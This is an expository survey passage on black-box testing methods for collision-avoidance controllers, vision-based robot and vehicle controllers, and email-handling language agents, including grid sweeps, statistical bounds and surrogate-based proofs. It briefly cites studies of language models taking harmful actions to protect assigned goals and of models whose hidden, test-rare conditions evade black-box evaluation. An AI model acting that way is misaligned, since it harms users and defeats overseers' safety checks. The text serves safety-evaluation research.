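# Black-box probing methods from small controllers, applied to vision and language agents

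## Small controllers, large agents and what a black-box probe can show

Black-box probing means testing a system without using any knowledge of how it works inside. The tester sets the system's inputs or surroundings, runs it, and records what it does. This approach suits small controllers, which are programs that repeatedly read a few measured quantities and choose an action, such as a thermostat or the software that turns a drone away from an approaching aircraft. When a program reads only seven numbers, a tester can try combinations of them on a grid, measure how strongly each one affects the outcome, change one to learn what caused a particular action, and calculate how much of the possible range the tests have covered.

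Researchers have also applied all four methods to agents, neural network systems that act over many steps based on images, text or both. Each input to such a system consists of thousands or millions of numbers, so nobody can test every possible input. How much the methods can still establish matters because developers use test results as evidence in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

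### Three systems

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu) gives turn advisories to an unmanned aircraft when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, list its seven inputs: the distance and angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Once a second, the system selects one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which leaves the course unchanged, or a left or right turn that is either weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second).

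The original controller is a set of lookup tables. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the designers divided six of the inputs into steps: 10 for the time, 41 for the distance, 39 for each of the two angles and 12 for each of the two speeds. That makes 89,799,840 combinations, and a table lists the expected cost of each advisory for every combination. There are five such tables, one for each possible previous advisory. In flight, the system rounds the encounter to the nearest grid point and issues the advisory with the lowest expected cost. The tables were too large for current avionics, so *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) replaced them with small neural networks. These networks became a standard test object, and Bak and Tran later found collisions in them.

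A robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model is a much larger system. The model turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup", into movements. *Vision Language Action Models in Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a review, also lists the robot's internal state as an input. At each step, the model outputs a short list of low-level commands, such as joint velocities and the opening of the gripper.

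The third system is a language model that handles email. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a synthetic mailbox of 65 messages and 46 tools for messages, calendar, contacts, tasks, folders, filters and settings. The model reads a request, calls a tool, receives the result and calls another, for at most 15 rounds. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) uses only five tools, which list, read, delete and send messages and search the contacts. Deletion there has no separate approval step, so if the user has told the agent to wait for permission, only the agent's compliance protects the messages.

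### State, sensor and policy

All three systems run in a closed loop, in which each action changes the situation that the system reads next. A turn alters the angle to the intruder one second later, and a clumsy gripper moves the soup can. The *state* is the full description of the situation at one moment: together with the next action and any outside disturbance, it determines the situation a moment later. A *sensor* turns the state into an observation, and a *policy* turns the observation into an action. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, write the sensor as a function

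$$o = h(s, \xi),$$

where $s$ is the state, $o$ the observation, and $\xi$ stands for whatever else affects the picture, such as lighting and weather. The policy then computes the action, $a = \pi(o)$. For the robot arm the instruction $l$ enters as well, and *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) writes $a_t = \pi(o_t, l)$: the observation changes at every step $t$ while the instruction stays the same throughout.

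A state-based controller is the special case of this scheme in which the sensor passes the state on unchanged, $h(s, \xi) = s$. The observation then has as many numbers as the state, and lighting and weather do not affect it. Bak and Tran treat ACAS Xu this way when they assume perfect sensor information. This is an idealisation, since a real aircraft has to estimate the intruder's position and speed from measurements, but it explains why small controllers are so convenient to test. Setting the seven numbers sets both the situation and the controller's input, whereas with a camera the same arrangement of objects can produce any number of different images.

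The email agent fits this scheme less well, because its own tool calls determine which part of the mailbox it receives. Including the latest call in the state fixes this, much as ACAS Xu includes its previous advisory in its inputs. Test environments may also be only partly closed-loop. In EmailBench, message reads use the original mailbox rather than a fully updated one, so an agent that moves a message and then looks again may find it in its old location.

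### Raw inputs, factors and judges

The sensor also determines what a tester can usefully vary. The *raw input* is everything the system receives, such as every pixel or every token (a word or a piece of one). A *factor* is a meaningful condition that the tester can set. For ACAS Xu the two are the same, since the distance to the intruder is a raw input that a tester would also want to vary. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, and almost none of the possible combinations give a picture of a table with a can on it. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a robustness study on simulated robot arms, instead varies seven factors: the layout of the objects, the camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the light, the background textures and the noise in the image.

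Factors for a language agent are harder to name, but they can be named. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) assign a model a goal that it can keep only by doing some harm, then vary both the goal and the harm. They also vary how they present the conflict, from a two-option question to a simulated mailbox where the model must use tools to find the facts.

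Setting a factor leaves most of the raw input unspecified. Many different prompts can state the same goal, so Jaipersaud and Creager average over paraphrases and over the order of the options. Researchers also choose which factors to test. Fei and colleagues picked seven common ones, and tests built on those seven won't reveal whether a hand reaching into the scene disrupts the robot.

A *judge* must then decide whether a run counts as a failure. It can be a rule, a person or another model. Aviation uses a rule, the near mid-air collision, which *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines as a horizontal separation below 500 feet and a vertical separation below 100 feet at the same moment. Bak and Tran keep the 500-foot threshold but replace the vertical one with the condition that the time to loss of vertical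 separation is zero, because the controller takes that time as an input. For the robot arm, Fei and colleagues record only whether the task was completed. Where no simulator can supply that answer, a model may have to, and *VISOR* (2026) proposes using a vision-language model.

Email tasks are harder to judge. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) compares the final state of the test environment with the correct one, so the agent can take any route and no second model is needed for grading. Singh and colleagues combine 258 fixed checks with 211 written criteria that a language model applies. A task passes if its combined score is at least one half and it meets every check marked as critical. Both components have gaps, since a check that a folder exists does not show that the right messages went into it, and the grading model works from an abbreviated record of the tool calls. Jaipersaud and Creager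 give their judge three labels: harmful, refusing, and neither. The third label separates agents that never reached the conflict from those that faced it and refused, which a yes-or-no judge would group together.

### What makes a probe black-box

"Black box" can describe a system that is hard to understand or one that a tester has limited access to, and the two meanings are easily confused. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) points out that people call a deep network a black box because its calculation is too complicated to understand. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define the term by access. Black-box access lets a tester design inputs, query the system and analyse the outputs. White-box access is full access, including to the weights (the numbers set by training), the activations (the values the network's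 units take on a given input) and the gradients, and it lets the tester train the model further. Grey-box access covers the many levels in between.

Access is the clearer criterion, and it is more useful for classifying probes than systems. A probe is black-box if it relies only on inputs, surroundings and behaviour, even when the tester has the weights. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, are small enough for proofs that use the weights, but a tester can also run them on chosen inputs and record the advisories.

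Several familiar methods look like tests from outside but fail this criterion. Saliency maps are heat maps that mark which parts of an image mattered to a network. To make them, researchers often blur or mask part of the image, which is an outside intervention. But they then measure the change in the network's logits (its raw scores for each possible action) or in its internal estimates of future reward, and one variety uses gradients, as Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) explain in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. Neuron coverage counts how many of a network's units the tests have activated, which requires reading those units, and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) marks it as grey-box. Even *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) includes methods that exploit the model's internal characteristics.

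With language models, token probabilities cause the most confusion about what counts as black-box, because many commercial interfaces return them. In their logit view, Jaipersaud and Creager infer a preference from the probabilities of two answer tokens. In their sampling view, they let the model respond freely many times and classify the responses. Only the sampling view is black-box. Casper and colleagues list sampling probabilities as requiring grey-box access, and *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) makes the same distinction.

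*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies records of tool calls as grey-box. That makes sense for an investigator who arrives after an incident and must get the logs from the operator. But a tester who runs the mailbox sees the calls directly, as the agent's actions.

Black-box probing gives evidence about the actual system, whatever its architecture. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) stresses this advantage in arguing that auditors should have at least black-box access. Casper and colleagues do not dispute that such access is useful, but they object that there are too many possible inputs to examine, so testers rely on their own ideas of what is relevant and miss failures elsewhere, such as those set off by a hidden trigger. Each of the four methods addresses a narrower question than whether the system is safe and relies on an assumption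 that its own results cannot establish.

| Method | Question | What it varies | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid sweep | Which combinations of values lead to failure? | Every input or factor, over all combinations of a fixed set of values | Behaviour between grid points resembles behaviour at them |
| Sensitivity analysis | How much of the variation in behaviour does each factor account for? | Many factors at once, over chosen ranges | The ranges, and the frequency of values within them, suit the intended use |
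| Counterfactual perturbation | Did this condition cause this action? | One thing in one particular case | The change disturbs nothing else and leaves a situation that makes sense to the system |
| Coverage metric | How much of a list have the tests exercised? | Nothing; it counts what other tests varied | The list includes the conditions that matter for failure |

### What a clean record proves

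One simulated encounter that ends in a near mid-air collision refutes the claim that the controller always prevents them, at least in that simulation. A single run without a failure rules out very little, but a short calculation shows how much a series of such runs establishes.

Suppose that each run fails with the same unknown probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ runs in a row all go well is $(1-p)^n$. Now look for the failure rate at which such a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

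$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -2.996$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the true failure rate were higher than about $3/n$, $n$ trials would all pass less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about $3/n$, and call this the rule of three. It has long been used in medicine, where a trial may end without any cases of some side effect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to tests of language models.

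For 300 clean runs the bound is 3/300, or 1% (the exact equation gives 0.994%). For 3 million it is one in a million. Each tenfold improvement requires ten times as many runs. If a robot arm needs a minute per attempt, 300 attempts take five hours and 3 million take nearly six years of nonstop work. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Testing combinations of conditions separately also requires more runs. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing agents that operate networks, budgets a few hundred runs for each combination where the goal is to show a damage rate below 1%. Seven factors that are each either present or absent make 128 combinations, which would require 38,400 runs at 300 each.

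The bound requires the runs to be independent. ACAS Xu is deterministic, so 300 runs of the same encounter amount to one observation, and the tester has to draw a new encounter each time. A language model that samples its answers varies between runs, but 300 attempts at one email task bound the failure rate only on that task, not on email in general. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) raises a related problem with developers' published figures. Some count repeated attempts at one task and others count tasks with up to 30 attempts each, and neither number can simply be used as $n$. The bound also applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the runs, so testing on encounters drawn evenly from the whole range of speeds and angles reveals little about the failure rate over a particular airport.

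Finally, a count of zero failures depends on how reliably the judge detects them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly investigators looked for harm in any trial that reports none. Here, the effect of missed failures can be calculated. If the judge overlooks half of all failures, a clean record of $n$ runs bounds the true rate at $6/n$, so 300 runs give a bound of 2% instead of 1%.

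## Grid sweeps over every input of a controller

A grid sweep divides the range of each input into steps and runs the system on every combination of the resulting values. If every combination passes, the tester knows only that the system passes at those points. Real inputs, such as those from an encounter between two aircraft, almost always fall between them. To draw conclusions about inputs between the tested points, the tester needs to know how quickly the system's behaviour can change from one point to the next.

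### When a finite grid proves something

Let the safety margin $m(x)$ be a number that is positive when the system is safe on input $x$, and zero or negative when it fails. For a robot arm it might be the smallest distance between the gripper and a person's hand, minus some required clearance. Assume that the margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between two inputs:

$$|m(x) - m(y)| \le L\,\lVert x - y \rVert.$$

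Mathematicians call $L$ a Lipschitz constant. Now cut a space of $d$ inputs into cubes with sides of length $h$, and test the centre of each cube. The corners are the points farthest from the centre. By Pythagoras, their distance from it is

$$\sqrt{d\,(h/2)^2} = \frac{h\sqrt{d}}{2}.$$

The margin can therefore fall by at most $L h\sqrt{d}/2$ between the centre of the cube and any other point in it. If the margin at every centre is above that amount, the margin is positive everywhere and the whole space is safe. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, prove that for neural networks the lowest value on the grid exceeds the true lowest value by at most this same amount.

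If every input runs from 0 to 1, $L = 1$, and the margin at every centre is 0.1, then the condition $h\sqrt{d}/2 < 0.1$ requires more than $5\sqrt{d}$ steps along each input.

| Inputs | Steps per input | Points to test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 5 | 12 | 248,832 |
| 7 | 14 | 105,413,504 |
| 100 | 51 | more than 10^170 |

Each new input multiplies the number of grid points. It also lengthens the diagonal of every cube, so the steps along the other inputs have to shrink.

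With 100 inputs, no arrangement of test points makes the sweep feasible. A test with a margin of 0.1 rules out failure only within a distance of 0.1, and in 100 dimensions a ball of that radius has a volume of about 10^-139.6, so covering the cube takes at least 10^139 tests. The tester can't leave a few gaps either, because even if the margin is exactly 0.1 at every tested point, the function could still fall at the maximum rate and reach zero inside a gap.

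The argument also needs an upper limit on $L$, which black-box testing cannot supply. A tester can calculate a slope from the margins at two nearby points, but the steepest slope observed is only a lower limit on $L$, since the margin may be steeper somewhere between the points. The upper limit has to come from another source, such as the network's weights or the physics of the machine.

For aircraft collisions, there may be no finite $L$. ACAS Xu chooses among five advisories, so two almost identical encounters can lie on opposite sides of a switching boundary. One then produces a left turn and the other a right turn, and the closest distance between the aircraft jumps from one encounter to the other.

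### Removing the gaps by rounding

Engineers can avoid needing $L$ by changing the system so that the controller receives only grid points. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, put a rounding step in front of a collision avoidance network. The network they tested handles one previous advisory and one value of the time to loss of vertical separation, so it has five inputs. With 32 distances, 41 values for each of the two angles and 4 for each of the two speeds, it can receive only 860,672 input combinations.

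Running Jia and Rinard's larger network on every input in the grid took 0.866 seconds on one processor core. ReluVal, a tool that analyses the calculation inside the network, took 171 seconds to check a single property. The sweep also gives an exact answer for the software that will fly, including its arithmetic rounding errors, which many verification tools ignore. However, the controller now responds to a slightly wrong position and speed, as the original lookup tables already did. Jia and Rinard recommend the method only for networks with few inputs.

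Aviation researchers now use such sweeps to repair networks as well as to test them. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) trained networks to reproduce the lookup tables of two simplified systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They split the turning system into 40 networks and swept 53,792 points for each. The vertical system has nine networks, with 4,053,465 points each. On average, the turning networks gave the correct advisory at 99.65% of the points and the vertical networks at 97.77%. They stored the correct advisory for every point the networks got wrong in a small table. The combined system checks this table first, so it must match the original at every grid point.

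That guarantee covers only the grid points, so at run time the system has to round each encounter to the nearest one. It also guarantees only agreement with the original tables, which are not collision-free themselves. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, the ACAS Xu table had a near mid-air collision probability of 1.55 in 10,000 in simulated encounters with sensor noise.

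Even for small controllers, the number of inputs determines whether a full grid sweep is practical. The simplified turning system holds both speeds constant, and Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) report in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that its table has 21.8 million states. Adding the two speeds back as inputs with only four values each, as Jia and Rinard did, would multiply that by 16, to about 349 million. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of a full ACAS Xu system would need about 1.2 billion points.

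### Searching backwards from a collision

All of these sweeps check one advisory at a time. A typical property requires the network to command a turn if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Researchers call this an open-loop property because it doesn't cover what happens after the turn begins. Such properties remain the standard test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes ten of them for the 45 ACAS Xu networks, in 186 combinations of property and network. Julian and Kochenderfer describe them as sanity checks. A controller could pass them all and still lead an aircraft into a collision through a series of individually reasonable turns.

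Bak and Tran set out to prove that no collision could occur at any point in an encounter. They kept the rounding but applied it to the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft. They chose assumptions that favour the controller. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the drone follows every advisory exactly and immediately, and the sensors are perfect. These assumptions rule out a slow pilot or noisy radar as the cause of any failure.

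An encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the controller's range. Simulating forwards from every possible start would waste most of the effort on encounters that end safely, so Bak and Tran started from the collisions instead. The collision zone is a circle with a radius of 500 feet. It takes four 500-foot squares to cover, whereas the controller's full range would take more than 46,000.

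They then divided the other quantities that describe a collision:

$$4 \times 11 \times 12 \times 240 \times 5 \times 2 = 1{,}267{,}200.$$

The factors are the 4 squares, 11 ranges for the drone's speed, 12 for the intruder's speed, 240 heading intervals of 1.5 degrees, 5 possible previous advisories, and 2 kinds of encounter. In one kind, both aircraft stay at the same altitude. In the other, their vertical separation shrinks to zero at the moment of collision.

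From each of these partitions, the search goes back one second at a time:

1. It assumes a particular advisory during the last second. The turn rate is then fixed, and the equations of motion give the exact set of positions from which the aircraft could have come.
2. It lists every rounded state that overlaps with this set.
3. It runs the networks on each of those rounded states. If a network would have issued the assumed advisory, the state stays in the search. If not, the aircraft could not have come from there, and the search drops it.
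4. It repeats these steps from the states that remain.

If every branch dies out, no encounter can end in that partition. If a branch reaches back beyond 60,760 feet, the rounded system has a path from a normal start to a collision. Bak and Tran then replay that encounter on the original networks without rounding. A collision in the replay is a real failure of the original system. If the aircraft miss each other, the rounding caused the apparent failure, and the search starts again with finer steps.

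Bak and Tran only execute the networks, without examining their weights, so the method works for networks of any size or type. But it requires aircraft equations that can be run backwards.

### The collisions it found

The search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that the original networks also produced. In one such collision, the drone is flying at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The controller commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the drone is too slow to get clear. A longer range might have prevented the collision.

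In a more troubling case, a fast intruder approaches from behind, but the drone is already clear of its path and there would be no collision without the collision avoidance system. The controller still commands a right turn and keeps the drone turning until it is back in front of the intruder, and the two pass within 254 feet of each other.

The usual measure of such systems can hide this kind of failure, because it compares the number of collisions with and without the system over many simulated encounters. A controller that prevents a hundred collisions and causes one gets a good score. The compressed networks had done well on such a test. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* reports that a single large network had a collision probability of 1.27 in 10,000 over 1.5 million encounters, lower than the table's.

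A collision with a slow intruder suggests that the controller mishandles a jump in one of its angle inputs. For more than two minutes the controller issues reasonable advisories, then switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the aircraft meet. At that moment the intruder crosses the line directly behind the drone, and the angle input jumps from −180 to 180 degrees even though the physical situation has hardly changed. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the same jump causes errors in their turning networks, and suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which change smoothly.

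### The comparison with random simulation

Bak and Tran also tested how well random simulation would have found these failures. They drew starting positions, angles and speeds evenly from the whole operating range, kept the same favourable assumptions, and ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for each kind of encounter. With both aircraft at the same altitude, the batches averaged 17.07 collisions. With changing altitude, they averaged 0.07, so at least 93 of the 100 batches had none.

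Someone who ran only one of those clean batches could use the rule of three to report, correctly, that the collision rate is below about two in a million. The actual rate was nearer one in 21 million. But they would be wrong to take the clean batch as evidence that there are no collisions.

The random runs were also misleading about which encounters are dangerous. In the same-altitude collisions they produced, the drone was slow, averaging 133 feet per second, and the intruder was fast, averaging 998. The backward search found collisions far outside that pattern.

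| Speeds in collisions (feet per second) | 150 million random runs | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest intruder, same altitude | 927.6 | 390.1 |
| Fastest drone, same altitude | 452.3 | 881.6 |
| Fastest drone, changing altitude | 343.0 | 964.1 |

An operator who relied on the random runs might have set a minimum speed of 500 feet per second for the drone and considered the problem solved. Adaptive methods are another alternative to a sweep. They use earlier runs to decide where to search next, but like random sampling, they do not prove that a range is free of failures.

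### What the successful proof covers

After the attempt on the full range failed, Bak and Tran restricted the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and halved the steps for position and speed. This time every branch ended. The proof took about 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases.

The result applies only to the rounded system. The original networks receive the exact position and speed, so they could issue a different advisory from the one used in the search. An operator could avoid this mismatch by flying the rounded version, which Bak and Tran suggest might appeal to certifiers because it behaves like a large lookup table.

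The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. If two aircraft approach head-on at 1,200 feet per second each, they close at 2,400 feet per second and cross the 1,000-foot width of the collision zone in 0.42 seconds, so they could enter and leave it between two checks. Bak and Tran say that existing techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, had already criticised an earlier ACAS Xu analysis for checking only at separate moments.

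According to Christensen and colleagues, the aviation standards for these systems limit ground speed to 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second. Nearly all of the speed range that Bak and Tran proved safe is above that limit. Their search found another collision in the original system at 964 feet per second, just below the range.

Other analyses of whole encounters use a network's weights to calculate every advisory it could issue within a small region of inputs. They are therefore not black-box probes, but they can avoid rounding. Clavière and colleagues work in continuous time, but they fix the speeds at 700 and 600 feet per second, keep the aircraft at the same altitude and start the encounter at 8,000 feet. Julian and Kochenderfer allow for delayed pilots and sensor errors, but fix the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second. Bak and Tran report that this proof took 227 hours of processor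 time, while their own method took 61 seconds at the same two speeds, on larger networks but without allowing for delay or error.

These methods also become harder to apply as inputs are added. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, split only the regions where the network could issue more than one advisory, because using small regions everywhere would take too much computation. For vertical advisories, *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) presents a method that either proves a network safe or lists all its unsafe regions. The test systems are still small. *Closing the Loop* (2026) analyses neural controllers together with the machines they steer, and its test systems include a cart and a simple vehicle, each with four state variables.

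### Why the method stops at images and text

A 224-by-224 colour image contains 150,528 numbers. If each could take only two levels, a quarter and three quarters of full brightness, a full sweep would test $2^{150{,}528}$ images, or about $10^{45{,}313}$. Even that sweep would prove almost nothing, because the distance from the centre of a cell to its corner would be $\sqrt{150{,}528}/4$, or about 97, so every tested image would need a margin above $97L$.

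A prompt is a sequence of separate tokens, so text has no points between the grid points, and a complete sweep would be a proof without $L$. But 20 tokens, the length of a very short email, can form about 10^94 sequences from a vocabulary of 50,000. At a million tests a second, roughly the speed of Jia and Rinard's sweep, testing them all would take about 10^88 seconds, far longer than the age of the universe (less than 10^18 seconds).

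Establishing a small $L$ for the network might let a tester skip most of the sequences. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) describes training a language model with a known limit on $L$. The model is small by current standards, with 145 million parameters. With the limit set at 10, it predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time. Matching the usual accuracy of about 39% raised the limit to 10^264. The true constant may be far lower, but a proof can only use an established limit.

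Researchers have applied grids to images by restricting them to inputs near one picture. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) combines such a grid with a Lipschitz constant to estimate how far an image can change before the network might give a different answer. Ruan and colleagues ask how many pixels can change in an image of a handwritten digit. Each image has 784 single pixels to examine, 306,936 pairs, and about 80 million triples. They stopped at pairs for the full-size images and tried triples only after shrinking the images to 196 pixels. The resulting guarantee covers only changes to a few pixels in one picture of a digit.

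Besides size, another obstacle for an agent that acts over many steps is working backward from a failure to the inputs that could have led to it. Bak and Tran could calculate where two aircraft had been one second earlier, but no comparable equation gives all the camera images that might precede a dropped can, or all the mailboxes that might precede a wrongly deleted message.

### Inputs that never occur

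Almost all of those 10^45,313 images look like coloured static, and almost all of the token sequences are gibberish. A robot in a kitchen will never receive them, so one could reasonably object that the count exaggerates the problem and that testers should care only about inputs that can occur.

The objection has some force for ACAS Xu too. In the first two collisions described above, the intruder flies at more than 1,100 feet per second, which is above the 600-knot limit, so a defender of the controller could dismiss both. But because the limit is precise, we can check the other collisions against it. The objection does not apply to the collision with the slow intruder, in which the aircraft fly at about 231 and 66 knots, well within the standards.

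For aircraft, the speed limit bounded the inputs that could occur. Anyone who makes this objection about images and text needs a similar description of the inputs that do occur, precise enough to decide whether a given input belongs. "Realistic kitchen scenes" is not precise enough. A perception surrogate, which generates images from a few physical quantities, is one attempt at such a description. They also need a reason to expect that inputs in use will stay within it. An aircraft cannot exceed its top speed, but an agent that reads email can receive a message from anyone who knows the address, including one written to make it fail. Finally, they need a way to draw conclusions about untested inputs from the tested ones, because the set of plausible kitchen images is also far too large to test completely.

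Someone who cannot describe the set exactly might instead give a probability for each kind of input. Testing then gives an estimate of how often the system fails rather than a proof, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on how closely the test inputs match those in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) examines models whose behaviour depends on a hidden condition that is rare in testing and more common in use. If the number of tests multiplied by the chance that any one of them meets the condition is around one or less, no method of analysing the results can reliably separate a safe model from an unsafe one. Choosing each test based on earlier answers does not remove the problem. If the condition appears in one test in a million, a million independent tests have a 37% chance of missing it, even if users meet it every day.

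## Sweeping a few physical factors in place of the image

A camera image has too many pixel values to sweep on a grid, but a few physical quantities often determine most of what matters in it. In an image from a taxiing aircraft, the position of the runway lines depends mainly on the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. A tester who could produce a suitable image for each combination of distance and heading could sweep those two quantities instead of the pixels.

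### Joining an image generator to the controller

A perception surrogate makes this possible. It is a generative model $g$ that takes the state $s$ and a few extra numbers $z$, called latent variables, and draws an image. The latent variables account for whatever makes two images of the same state differ. Passing the image to the controller $\pi$ gives

$$a = \pi(g(s, z)),$$

which turns a handful of numbers into an action. The image is now only an intermediate step in the calculation, so methods for state-based controllers apply again.

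A tester can probe this joined system as a black box by running it on many states and latent values, but the points between those tested remain unchecked. The proofs described below cover these points by dividing the state space into cells and calculating every action that could occur within each cell. This calculation uses the weights of both networks, so the proofs are not black-box.

### Keeping an aircraft on the runway

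*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) introduced this construction for a small aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. A neural network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, $p$, and its heading error, $\theta$. A simple rule then sets the steering angle to $-0.74p - 0.44\theta$.

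The training data were 10,000 flight-simulator images, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway. The original colour images measured 200 by 360 pixels, according to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024). Katz and colleagues shrank the images to 8 by 16 grey pixels, which reduced the controller's input from 216,000 numbers to 128.

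Their surrogate began as a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network, the generator, learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from the training images. They then trained a smaller, simpler network to reproduce the generator's images, because most verification tools could not handle the original architecture. The smaller network takes four numbers as input: the position, the heading and two latent variables, which are meant to capture changes along the runway, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

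Katz and colleagues divided positions from −11 to 11 metres and headings from −30 to 30 degrees into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell, the analysis has three steps:

1. A verification tool finds the smallest and largest steering angles that the controller could choose for any state in the cell and any latent values.
2. The equations of motion give a region that contains every position and heading the aircraft could have one time step later.
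3. The analysis marks every cell that overlaps this region as reachable.

A starting cell is safe if no chain of reachable cells leads off the runway, whose edges are 10 metres from the centreline. Katz and colleagues proved that every starting position on the runway is safe as long as the heading error is reasonably small. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft that start near an edge and point outwards, probably because they have no time to turn. They also proved that an aircraft starting on the runway within 10 degrees of the right heading reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

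They checked the generated images by measuring the distance from each training image to the nearest image the surrogate could generate. A distance of 1 is equivalent to changing a single pixel from white to black. The check exposed a faulty surrogate that generated the runway only as it looks between two dashes. Because the check used the training images, it does not show how closely the surrogate would match a new image. As in the covering argument for grids, a small distance guarantees a similar action only if there is a limit on how quickly the controller's output can change as the image changes.

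The set of generated images also depends partly on the researchers' choices. The surrogate often generated flawed images when a latent variable was near −1 or 1, so Katz and colleagues limited both variables to between −0.8 and 0.8. This hardly changed the distances to the training images, but it means the proofs don't cover images generated outside those limits.

### Stopping a car in time

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) applied the method in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* to a car that must brake before it hits a stationary vehicle. The state is the distance, up to 60 metres, and the speed, up to 30 metres per second. They divided each range into 100 intervals, which gives 10,000 cells of 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. The controller adjusts the brakes 20 times a second using a 32 by 32 pixel greyscale image, which a GAN generates from the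 distance and four latent variables.

At first, the analysis could not prove any cell safe, even for an almost stationary car at the far end of the range, because it rounded the car's possible positions up to whole cells. A car moving at 0.3 metres per second covers 1.5 centimetres in a twentieth of a second. If it crosses the edge of its cell in that time, the analysis marks the whole neighbouring cell as reachable, including the far side 60 centimetres away. After 100 such steps, the car reaches the obstacle in the analysis.

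Cai and colleagues reduced the problem by joining several steps of the loop into one larger network and rounding only at the end. With three steps joined, they proved 2,669 cells safe. Another 3,463 had collisions in simulation, and the remaining 3,868 (38.7%) stayed unresolved. Letting the controller act only 10 times a second cut the unresolved share to 7.4% but increased the number of unsafe cells by 1.7%. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues describe the same conflict between controller performance and ease of analysis in the taxiing study, which assumed that the steering changes only once a second.

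Akinwande and colleagues have since either proved each cell of this benchmark safe or found a collision in it. They first ran a black-box search of 5,000 random simulations per cell. For the cells without a collision, they then combined several proof methods. The most productive method, which works backwards from the collision much as Bak and Tran did for ACAS Xu, proved 3,774 of the 6,536 safe cells safe. The whole analysis took 1,043 GPU hours.

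| Images and surrogate | Analysis | Safe | Unsafe | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey, GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour, world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

On the colour version, they had resolved over 80% of the cells, and nearly all of the rest were still unanalysed. To get this result, they replaced the attention network that the released controller uses to estimate distance, which is hard to verify, with a convolutional one. In a separate comparison with a budget of 10 processor hours, they could verify 120 cells with the convolutional network and only 10 with an attention network of the released size. However, the attention network estimated distance more accurately, with an average error of 0.17 metres compared with 0.38 for the convolutional network.

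### Why the latent variables should mean something

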